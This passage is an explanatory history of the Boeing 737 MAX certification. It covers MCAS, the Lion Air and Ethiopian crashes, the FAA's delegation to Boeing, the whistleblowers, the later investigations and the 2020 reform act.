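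Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting Administrator, told the House committee in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require such an alert. But once Boeing had included it in the approved design, every MAX had to have one that worked. Boeing was knowingly delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design, whereas the employees in the MCAS emails were discussing whether an approved or soon-to-be-approved design was safe enough.

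### Why the representatives did not tell the FAA

The House staff identified four matters that authorized representatives knew about but did not report to the FAA: the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, the ten-second reaction time, the repeated activations and the inoperative alert. The staff accepted that not all these omissions broke FAA rules or guidance.

FAA rules required representatives to report a danger only if the design broke a regulation, so they did not have to report the ten-second result. In the June 2016 case, the representative raised the problem with the people who knew the system best, as a conscientious engineer inside a company would. They gave an answer, and the representative then had no formal reason to take the matter further.

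According to Dostert, Boeing required its representatives to get permission before contacting the FAA, and many were unwilling to speak up because the company reviewed some issues in groups. Dostert also writes that FAA managers told the manager of General Electric's ODA that GE's representatives should not call, because the local office did not have the resources to answer their questions.

Some representatives may also have been afraid. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, at the height of certification work on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

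These figures describe only the representatives who answered, and those who had felt pressure might have been keener than others to reply, or more nervous about doing so. The House staff write at one point that 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. The survey also covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it can't show that anyone kept quiet about MCAS out of fear. But Boeing did learn from it, before the FAA approved the MAX, that many of the people acting for the agency doubted their own independence. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who led the MAX programme, said in interviews that they had known about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

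The House staff argued that a clear route to the FAA, and encouragement to use it, might have dramatically improved the aircraft's safety. But if every doubt had to be passed on, the few engineers in the FAA's Boeing office might easily have missed the one email that mattered. A narrower duty to report any evidence that a failure could be catastrophic would have covered the ten-second result, and arguably the exchange of June 2016. It would not have covered the alert, which needs a simpler rule that a company must tell the FAA when it is delivering aircraft that don't match their approved design.

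### FAA engineers and the rudder cables

FAA engineers could not always get a problem fixed, even when they knew about it. The clearest case on the MAX was the design of its rudder cables. These carry the pilots' commands to the rudder, the upright surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. If an engine breaks apart, flying fragments can cut the cables.

Engineers had good reason to take this risk seriously. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10, United Airlines flight 232, broke apart and severed the hydraulic lines that powered the rudder and other control surfaces. The crew crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died. FAA regulations require designers to minimize the hazard from such a failure. In 1997 the agency considered the rudder cable on the previous generation of 737. It did not insist on changes, but it warned Boeing that it would revisit the issue if the plane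 got new or more powerful engines.

The MAX had new engines. In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to show that the cables complied without changing the design, and at least six FAA specialists refused to agree to it. The dispute went to an internal safety review, where a four-person board that included Collins brought in a panel of four more engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the proposed method did not meet the regulation's minimum level of safety. The board agreed and sent the panel's report to the manager responsible.

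The reply was that the deciding authority had considered the recommendations and determined that the certification followed all rules, orders and procedures. This did not address the panel's objection, which was about the safety of the design, but it closed the case, and the FAA certified the MAX with the cables unchanged.

The House staff write that managers overruled 18 of the FAA's technical experts. Their own breakdown is 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot, while Dostert puts the number of engineers and managers who shared the concern at about a dozen. Whichever count is right, it was a large group. FAA managers may overrule specialists, and it can be reasonable to accept a very unlikely failure, but a decision against so many informed people needed an explanation of why they were wrong. (The rudder cables played no part in either crash.)

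FAA engineers had pushed for the internal review process. Dostert describes a board of two managers and two union representatives that can make recommendations to senior managers but can't impose them. He proposed replacing it with an anonymous system under an outside body, like the one NASA runs for pilots. That would protect engineers who were afraid to come forward, but it would not have settled the rudder dispute. The managers already knew what the objection was and how many people supported it, but the engineers had no way to make them answer it.

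A dispute over lightning protection on the 787 followed a similar course, although the FAA did not rule on it until early 2019, between the two MAX crashes. The aircraft's carbon-fibre structure conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wings to stop a lightning strike from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary, and it left the foil off about 40 sets of wings before seeking the FAA's approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

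One FAA official told the House staff that he thought Boeing was gaming the system by building the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change, because it could then argue that scrapping the wings would cost millions of dollars. None of the aircraft reached customers before the approval, so Boeing took a financial risk in building them. But the more it spent, the harder it became for the FAA to refuse. In June 2019 an FAA employee also objected that managers were delegating the related safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule". If that account is right, the FAA was letting Boeing assess a critical system because of the staff shortage that the Inspector General had reported in 2015.

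### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

The last known warning before the first crash came from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737. Pierson, a retired naval officer who had commanded a squadron, emailed the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, on 9 June 2018. He said pressure to keep up with the production schedule was affecting quality control and safety. "[A]ll my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.

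Campbell met Pierson in July, five weeks later. The only account of their conversation in the House committee's findings comes from Pierson's testimony in December 2019. He said he told Campbell that the military would temporarily halt production over safety problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The email, written at the time, is better evidence than an account given 17 months after the conversation, though Pierson gave that account to Congress in public.

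Boeing continued to increase production of the MAX and brought back retired employees to keep the lines moving. In February 2020, Reuters reported that Boeing had found debris in the fuel tanks of many undelivered MAX aircraft, which gave some support to Pierson's general concern. Tools and other objects left inside aircraft were among the problems the 2015 settlement was meant to end.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about three months after the meeting. Pierson had warned in his email about how Boeing built the aircraft, not about the fault in MCAS. That fault was in the design, so even a perfectly assembled MAX would have relied on one sensor.

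The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the Lion Air flight was a replacement, fitted after the aircraft left Renton. A repair shop in Florida had rebuilt it the previous year, and a mechanic in Indonesia installed it the day before the crash. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical trouble before its sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off, so a manufacturing defect is harder to rule out there. Such a defect could explain the wrong reading, but the aircraft should have been able to survive one wrong reading.

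## October 2018 to December 2019: two crashes, the grounding and the first public disclosures

### Three flights with a false reading

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a MAX from Bali to Jakarta. The same aircraft crashed the next morning as flight 610. A mechanic had just fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. As the plane left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall, and his instruments disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS started pushing the nose down. After the third time, the captain cut electrical power to the stabilizer. When he restored the power, the problem came back, so he cut the power again for the rest of the flight. The crew moved the stabilizer with a hand wheel and landed safely in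 Jakarta.

The crew on the previous night's flight had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was travelling as a passenger. The captain recorded the disagreeing instruments and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the shaking control column or the fact that he had cut power to the stabilizer. The next crew took off on Flight 610 with the same faulty sensor and no record of the action that had saved the aircraft.

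MCAS activated more than 20 times on flight 610, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches while the first officer looked for a procedure in the handbook. The captain then handed over control, but the first officer's corrections were too short to counteract MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

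The captain's angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed within a minute of take-off on 10 March 2019. The airline said its MAX pilots had received training on the guidance that followed the Lion Air crash. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, but only after MCAS had pushed the nose down. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that the pilots could not move the stabilizer with the hand wheel. They restored power to the stabilizer, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

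Ethiopia's investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew had attempted the recommended procedure. Critics correctly pointed out that the crew had left the engines at high power and had not completed the checklist, but the checklist was much harder to follow with the control column shaking, the instruments disagreeing and the ground close. Even the crew that survived worked out what to do only after three activations.

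### The FAA's emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to deal with an unsafe condition. The FAA warned that a falsely high reading from a single sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and the aircraft might hit the ground. Crews were to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved without a command and they saw any of nine other signs.

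The directive did not mention MCAS or the Lion Air crash. *The New York Times* reported in July 2019 that a draft had named MCAS, but an FAA manager told the agency's engineers at the last minute to remove it. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator that summer, later told Congress that the FAA thought the name might confuse pilots in an emergency because it did not appear in any document they had. He said the agency wanted pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not to troubleshoot MCAS.

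This argument has some merit, since a pilot with seconds to act needs an instruction more than an explanation, and the checklist contained the step that had worked on 28 October. But the name MCAS was missing from pilots' documents because Boeing had asked to leave it out and the FAA had agreed. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who spoke for a society of human-factors specialists, told the committee that an MCAS failure looked significantly different from a runaway stabilizer, so pilots would take longer to recognize it. She thought the list of signs was too general to help, and criticized the FAA for not requiring training.

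One of the nine signs was the AOA Disagree alert, "if the option is installed", which on most of the fleet it was not.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information. On 27 November its officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and said the design treated the software and a trained pilot as parts of one system. A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots hadn't known the software was on the aircraft. Boeing expected to have a fix in about six weeks.

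### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

By the time it issued the directive, the FAA had decided that the permanent answer was to change the design. It still had to judge whether the MAX could carry passengers until the change was ready. On 3 December it produced an estimate using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a method for predicting how many accidents a known fault will cause. The House committee gives these figures:

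| Assumption or result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pilots who would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation | 1 in 100 |
| Size of the eventual fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Period covered | 30 years |
| Deaths in each crash | Everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board |
| Date by which Boeing would have a fix | July 2019 |
| Fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed MCAS | More than 15 |
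| Deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS | More than 2,900 |

Even allowing for the FAA's emergency directive warning pilots, the estimate predicted a fatal crash roughly every two years. The House staff considered it a gamble to let the MAX keep flying after that result. But the decision about grounding depended on the risk over the next eight months, because nobody was proposing to leave the fault in place for 30 years.

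The fleet reached 387 aircraft by March 2019, about a twelfth of the full fleet of 4,800. If the full fleet would have one crash every two years, a twelfth of it would have one every 24 years, so the risk of a crash in eight months would be roughly 3 percent. That is high for a known fault in an airliner, but it helps explain why officials thought they could wait.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten failed to respond properly, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would be about one in four. When the FAA made its estimate, two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed. Neither crew had the directive, and two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they did not support the assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond properly.

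The Inspector General later reviewed the FAA's risk assessment. The agency's steps were in line with its usual process, which relies heavily on its engineers' judgement, HSToday reported. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* adds that the FAA had not updated its order on these assessments for more than a decade and lacked measurable data on human performance. The most important number in the MAX estimate therefore rested largely on judgement.

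### Why the fleet kept flying

A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office saw the estimate on 11 December 2018. It is unclear how much more widely it was shared. Ali Bahrami, who had returned to the FAA in 2017 as its head of aviation safety, told the House committee's staff that he knew the method but not the details of this analysis. The FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known about it.

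Dickson told Congress in December 2019 that the FAA "really didn't know" the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. In later written answers, he said the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The full investigation took another year, but the FAA already understood the fault well enough to order a design change.

On 17 December 2018, Boeing told FAA officials that it had not redone its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. It had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, an assumption that the crash of flight 610 had just contradicted. Boeing maintained that it had broken no rules. House staff asked Bahrami whether what the FAA learned after the crash had raised serious red flags for him. He said it had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

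In January 2019 the FAA's Boeing office began its own review of MCAS, which gave the agency its first full picture of how the software worked. A draft dated 8 February found no violations by Boeing, and the FAA never finished it. On 14 February Bahrami briefed the committee's leaders, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off".

Meanwhile Boeing proposed that pilots need only read about the revised software, without any computer or simulator training. The FAA replied on 1 March that it doubted this would be enough, but agreed to a simulator evaluation of the proposal, set for 13 March. By then a second MAX had crashed. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft since the first crash, all with the original MCAS.

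### The groundings of March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAX aircraft on the day of the crash. China's aviation authority was the first regulator to act, on 11 March. The same day the FAA told other countries that it did not have the data to draw any conclusions or take action.

By 12 March, countries including Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the MAX. At 6:10 that evening the FAA said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding order. It added that no other authority had given it data that would justify one.

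Boeing supplied some of the missing evidence the next morning. In a call with Bahrami, its staff overlaid the flight paths of the two aircraft to show how similar they were. They also said that a part found at the Ethiopian crash site showed the flaps had been up, a condition for MCAS to activate. Bahrami then went to Dan Elwell, the acting Administrator, and told him they had to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. on 13 March, after 51 other regulators had acted. It cited evidence from the site and newly refined satellite data.

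The FAA was waiting for evidence that the crashes had a common cause, whereas other regulators were willing to ground the aircraft because the accidents looked alike. The FAA's position had some justification, since a regulator that grounds an airliner after every crash would often be wrong. But the FAA also had an estimate from December, which most other regulators lacked, and it implied that the chance of a second MCAS crash within about three months was only around 1 percent. When a second new MAX crashed soon after take-off, the FAA had good reason to doubt that estimate, even before it could prove that MCAS was responsible.

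No MAX crashed during the two days the FAA waited to ground the fleet. Its December 2018 decision to let the fleet fly until July, relying on pilots to handle the fault, did more harm.

### Pierson's letters and testimony

Ed Pierson, who had warned managers about the Renton factory in the summer of 2018, retired from Boeing that August. After the Lion Air crash he tried repeatedly to reach the company's lead investigator, and on 19 December he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A company lawyer spoke to him in January. On 19 February 2019 Pierson wrote to every member of Boeing's board, asking them to pass his concerns to the FAA and to accident investigators in the United States and Indonesia. He received no reply and wrote to the board again two days after the Ethiopian crash.

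He and his lawyers then sent three letters to the FAA, three to the National Transportation Safety Board and one to the Secretary of Transportation. He testified before the House committee on 11 December 2019.

He had not worked on the design of the MAX, and the House staff found no evidence that the production problems he described in his testimony contributed to either accident. Some of those problems were already public, as *The Seattle Times* had reported in September 2018 that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule. But his letters established that Boeing's most senior people received a detailed warning between the crashes, and when they received it.

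Muilenburg told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and given him its findings. Pierson denied hearing back. Muilenburg also acknowledged that Boeing had not slowed production in response to Pierson's 2018 warning. Boeing cut the rate from 52 aircraft a month to 42 in April 2019 and stopped the line in January 2020, when about 400 undelivered aircraft were in storage. The House staff attribute the stoppage to scheduling and deliveries, not to Pierson's warnings.

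Members of both parties pressed Dickson at the hearing, which led the FAA to interview Pierson for three hours and speak to more than a dozen employees at Renton. Pierson was impressed by the officials he met but called the agency's response "dangerously slow".

### Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who studied past crashes to make new aircraft safer, filed an internal ethics complaint seven weeks after the Ethiopian crash. Gates, Miletich and Kamb reported it in *The Seattle Times* that October. Ewbank alleged that managers had blocked safety improvements to the MAX to keep costs down for airlines. One was synthetic airspeed, which he had worked on in 2014. According to CNN (2019), the complaint said that the MAX's chief test pilot and other engineers had wanted to study it. Boeing told CNN that it kept such complaints confidential and would not discuss them.

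David Schaper of NPR reported that Ewbank's allegations echoed others the House committee had already heard. But Ewbank was an engineer with direct experience of the decision, and he was again working at Boeing. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2020 that he thought synthetic airspeed might have prevented the crashes.

Before the complaint became public, Boeing had sent it to the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, according to TravelPulse's *Engineer Claims Boeing Prioritized Cost Over Safety During 737 MAX Development*, which cites *The New York Times*. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chairman, said Boeing had not given the complaint to his committee, although the committee had asked for such documents in April. Ewbank himself later gave details to the committee's lead investigator.

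### Company records

The committee began its investigation within days of the Ethiopian crash and eventually received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao ordered the Inspector General on 19 March to compile a factual history of the MAX's certification, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). In April whistleblowers began contacting staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, at first about the improper training and certification of pilots.

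The House committee released some of Boeing's records at a hearing on 30 October 2019. They included the email in which an employee asked about MCAS's reliance on one sensor, and a requirements document that recorded the danger of a pilot taking ten seconds to react. Accident investigators could work out from the flight recorders what MCAS had done, but the records showed what people at Boeing had known about it before the crashes, which neither Pierson's letters nor Ewbank's complaint could establish.

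Members also asked Muilenburg about Boeing's 2016 survey on undue pressure. He replied that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting it. His answer did not address the problem, because employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so. The FAA's estimate of more than 15 future crashes became public at the December hearing, a year after the agency made it.

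### The FAA takes back airworthiness certificates

On 26 November 2019, two weeks before that hearing, the FAA told Boeing that the agency alone would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. Until then, Boeing's own unit could approve finished aircraft on the agency's behalf. The decision gave the FAA control over when each of the hundreds of undelivered aircraft in storage could go to an airline.

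It also added an FAA check at the end of the production process that Pierson had criticized. But it did not change who made findings about the design, where the FAA had missed the danger of MCAS.

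## 2019–2021: what the investigations said about delegation

Several official inquiries examined the MAX between 2019 and 2021. They broadly agreed that Boeing had expected too much of pilots and that information about MCAS had not reached the right people. They disagreed about whether delegation was to blame, partly because accident investigators were explaining two crashes, while the others were judging how the FAA had approved the aircraft.

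### What the accident investigators found

Indonesia's investigators published their final report on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2019 and listed nine contributing factors, five of which concerned the design and the manuals. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and made relying on one sensor seem acceptable. The manuals did not explain MCAS, and the AOA Disagree alert did not work.

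The other four concerned maintenance and the crews. The Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor without noticing, and the investigators could not establish that the mechanic in Bali had tested it properly after fitting it. The previous night's crew had left important details out of the log. On the last flight, the pilots did not manage the alarms, the checklist and the radio calls effectively. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses the pilots had already shown in training.

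Ethiopia's final report on flight 302, published in December 2022, blamed the repeated nose-down commands that MCAS issued after a false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The Board also thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault.

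Indonesia's investigators did not list delegation among their nine contributing factors. A more careful repair or a better response from the crew might have saved one flight or both, but in any large fleet sensors will fail and crews will make mistakes, and an airliner has to be able to survive that. The experts who reviewed the certification had to explain why nobody had made sure the MAX could survive such failures and mistakes.

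### Four verdicts on the FAA and Boeing

The FAA itself set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, in June 2019. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, who spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's compliance records. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they wrote that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently engaged. They found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. They believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

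The panel recommended that the FAA be more directly involved in safety-critical work and have enough experienced engineers that it never delegated work because it was short of them. The panel also wanted Boeing's representatives to be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, five experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary, reached a more favourable verdict in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). It called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that radical changes could make flying less safe. It also found that the FAA had made appropriate decisions about how closely to be involved in each part of the MAX. This finding is hard to reconcile with the international panel's findings, or with the committee's own observation that information from Boeing had played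 a key role in those decisions.

The committee described its approach as collaborative and did not evaluate MCAS technically. When asked about possible mistakes in approving the MAX, its co-chair Lee Moak said that was for other groups to investigate, according to HeraldNet. The committee's endorsement is therefore better evidence about delegation in general than about the MAX. Some of its recommendations were still quite critical. It wanted the FAA to require safety management systems at manufacturers. It also wanted aircraft tests to include pilots like those who would fly the aircraft, and several failures at once, which Boeing's tests of MCAS had not included.

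The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee were much harsher in September 2020. They attributed the crashes to failures including faulty technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They blamed the poor oversight on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. One of their five main themes was "conflicted representation", their term for the authorized representatives' divided position. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, had said in January 2020 that the Special Committee's review "clearly dispels the narrative" of a broken certification system, Ripon Advance reported.

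The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General took a position between these in February 2021. Its auditors accepted that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the process and structure of Boeing's unit "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were still struggling to combine their own certification work with supervising the company. The FAA had begun to address both problems, but the auditors were not convinced that it could identify the next serious risk at Boeing. They made 14 recommendations to improve certification and oversight, and Gates quotes their warning that "much work remains".

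### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation start with the safety record. According to the Special Committee, US airlines had 80.9 deaths per 100 million passengers boarded in the 1996 financial year and 0.6 in 2019. Over the same period, companies took on a growing share of certification work.

These figures are limited evidence that delegation is safe. The year 1996 was unusually deadly, and the committee credits the improvement to technology, training and procedures as well as oversight. The US figures also exclude the two MAX crashes, because Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines are foreign carriers. Still, such a record would be hard to explain if delegation were generally dangerous.

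Canada and Europe also delegate some oversight, and the international panel wrote that most aviation authorities do. Congressman Jack Brooks complained in 1973 that "the regulated are regulating themselves", but Congress left the system in place, and in 2012 and 2018 it told the FAA to delegate more. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board said the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, and that the concept was not at fault. But Boeing's arrangement went further than most. The FAA let the company's unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans from the start, and the international panel did not think the agency commonly did this elsewhere.

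The strongest argument for delegation is probably expertise. Boeing's engineers work with new technology every day, while engineers who move from industry to the FAA can gradually lose touch with it. When the committee reported, the FAA's certification service had about 1,340 staff and relied on about 7,500 designees. The committee thought the agency could not take on all the designees' work, and that trying would create a backlog that delayed new safety equipment as well as new aircraft.

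The committee also rejected the term "self-certification". An engineer needed eight years of relevant experience to join Boeing's unit, and the company had to shield members from commercial pressure and let them report such pressure anonymously. On the MAX, the FAA had at first kept 58 of 93 certification plans, and it delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing only after several years of its own review.

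The arguments for delegation did not require the FAA to delegate the review of MCAS to Boeing. Even if the agency can't match Boeing's expertise across a whole aircraft, it can study a few functions closely, and defenders say delegation frees it to do so. A fairer question about the MAX is whether FAA engineers would have found the danger if they had reviewed MCAS themselves.

### Would FAA engineers have found the danger?

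FAA engineers could judge MCAS only as Boeing had described it to them, so keeping final approval at the FAA would not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have made clear which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received Boeing's hazard assessment only as a summary, and too late to influence the design.

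The panel's belief that FAA involvement would have helped therefore depends on the FAA knowing the details of MCAS. If the agency had known them, the panel's members thought, it would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal record of how a company will deal with a new or disputed feature. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the regulations had not anticipated. Preparing the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column. This is informed speculation, but each step is plausible, and none assumes that FAA engineers were more skilled than Boeing's.

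Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but the panel found that information about it had gone to "disconnected groups", which made it difficult for anyone to see what the whole system could do. A single team responsible for the whole function, from its design to the pilots' training, would have had a much better chance of seeing this. Adding more reviewers who worked separately would not have fixed the problem and might have made it worse.

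The FAA had few people to put on such a team. Its Boeing office had two technical staff for each of the company's aircraft programmes, and the agency had very few human-factors specialists working on certification. These specialists, who study how people behave under stress, were probably the most likely to ask why Boeing expected pilots to respond within four seconds. But extra staff could not have asked about a redesign that nobody had told them about.

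Boeing's authorized representatives had access that FAA engineers did not, and at least four of them knew about the ten-second result, but they lacked independence. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing agreed to a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA alleged undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In one case, the FAA also alleged that Boeing had set up the unit improperly.

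The problem extended beyond the MAX. A worker named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he was responsible for testing engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing General Electric engines to pass the same tests.

These cases do not prove that any representative approved MCAS against their own judgement. Even so, an FAA engineer who saw the ten-second result would have had no training goal to protect and would not have needed Boeing's permission to tell the agency. This is the most likely way direct review could have prevented the crashes, but FAA engineers would have needed the documents that Boeing treated as internal.

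### Managers and the safety-culture survey

An independent engineer would still have had to persuade the FAA's managers. In the disputes over the rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, direct review worked as intended until managers overruled the FAA specialists who had objected to the designs. A written finding that one broken sensor could lead to a catastrophe might have been harder to dismiss, but the earlier disputes give little reason to be sure.

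A survey of FAA staff suggests that many of them would have expected to lose such an argument. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization, ran the survey for the FAA between October 2019 and February 2020. About a quarter of the 7,100 people in the FAA's Aviation Safety division responded, according to FlightGlobal. MITRE also interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders and held focus groups.

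In MITRE's draft, which the House Transportation Committee lists as dated 28 February 2020, 49 percent of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) reported that only 39 percent thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on the FAA's safety decisions. One employee described the message to staff as "Don't rock the boat" with Boeing, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*.

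Three-quarters of the division did not respond, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Many respondents had probably never worked on a Boeing aircraft, and MITRE ran the survey while the MAX was constantly in the news. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what the MAX's reviewers thought in 2016, but they are consistent with the fears of retaliation that the Inspector General had reported in the FAA's Boeing office in 2012.

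The FAA sent the survey results to Congress in August 2020. Its Administrator, Stephen Dickson, called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees did not trust the agency to take their concerns seriously, and said the FAA was creating a confidential reporting programme, Shepardson reported. Congress later required the FAA to repeat the survey every year, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*.

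### Rules that a dangerous design could satisfy

Even a well-informed engineer with supportive managers would have had to apply the FAA's own guidance, which contained the four-second assumption. The guidance tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognize a malfunction and three more before reacting. Manufacturers had come to treat this as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave, although test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming. The international panel found no studies supporting the figure. It traced the three seconds to guidance from the 1960s, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

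Boeing's calculations could meet a requirement without covering what MCAS might do. One rule requires an aircraft to remain controllable after the stabilizer has moved the wrong way for three seconds. Boeing calculated that movement as 0.6 degrees, using the ordinary electric trim's speed of 0.2 degrees a second. At MCAS's speed of 0.27 degrees a second, the stabilizer would have moved about 0.8 degrees in three seconds, and a full activation moved it 2.5 degrees.

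Boeing also had to show that a "hazardous" MCAS failure would happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Its calculation used a probability of one in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so this requirement alone would allow the fault itself to occur as often as once in 10,000 hours. The panel said this was not a standard approach.

Its members were also less sure than the other investigators that the MAX complied with every rule. They asked the FAA to recheck the plane's compliance with three regulations, and thought that MCAS might count as part of a system for identifying a stall. FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to trigger such a system by mistake.

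An FAA engineer who followed the guidance on reaction times might well have accepted, as Boeing did, that pilots would react within four seconds. The better reason to reject the design was the principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, but to apply it, the engineer would have needed to know what happened when a pilot took ten seconds to react.

The FAA's recertification of the MAX was the closest thing to a test of direct review. Before clearing the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, the agency made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. It also required Boeing to document how the changes would affect the speed trim system. The new version of MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not keep activating on a false reading. The test was limited, though, because the FAA's engineers now knew which problems to look for, which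 they had not in 2016.

Boeing had some influence over the evidence even when the FAA was in charge. In December 2020, investigators for Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, reported that the company had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They wrote that Boeing staff had reminded the pilots beforehand to use the trim switch quickly. Those pilots reacted in about four seconds, while a pilot in a separate test took about 16. The FAA said the report contained unsubstantiated allegations and that the agency was confident it had fixed the aircraft's safety problems. The redesigned MCAS depended much less on a fast response, but if the investigators were right, the FAA had let Boeing coach pilots in a test of the same assumption about reaction times that had failed before.

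## 2020–2024: the certification reform act and how it was carried out

In December 2020, days after the Senate investigators criticized the simulator tests, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) with support from both parties, as part of a large spending bill. It became law on 27 December. Most of its main provisions address a specific failure on the MAX.

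The 2020 act kept the ODA programme but restored some of the older controls on delegation. Mike Dostert, the FAA engineer, had wanted Congress to cancel much of what companies could do under the programme and return to designees whom the FAA chose itself. The act was still a change of direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* notes that Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate. By Dostert's account, a 2018 law required the agency to delegate a finding to an authorized company unless it could prove a need to keep it. The 2020 act removed parts of the 2018 provisions.

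### Systems that act without the pilot

Most of the FAA specialists who needed to understand MCAS had an outdated description of it. Section 105 of the act requires makers of airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information", even when the agency has delegated the work. They must submit:

- the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew
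- any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic
- any handling problem that breaks the rules unless software corrects it
- a safety assessment of any system whose failure could be that serious

All of this applies to MCAS, and the second item would have covered Boeing's finding that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. A manufacturer must also report any later discovery or design change that materially changes what it has submitted, as the 2016 redesign of MCAS did. Pilots' manuals must describe such a system and explain what to do if it fails.

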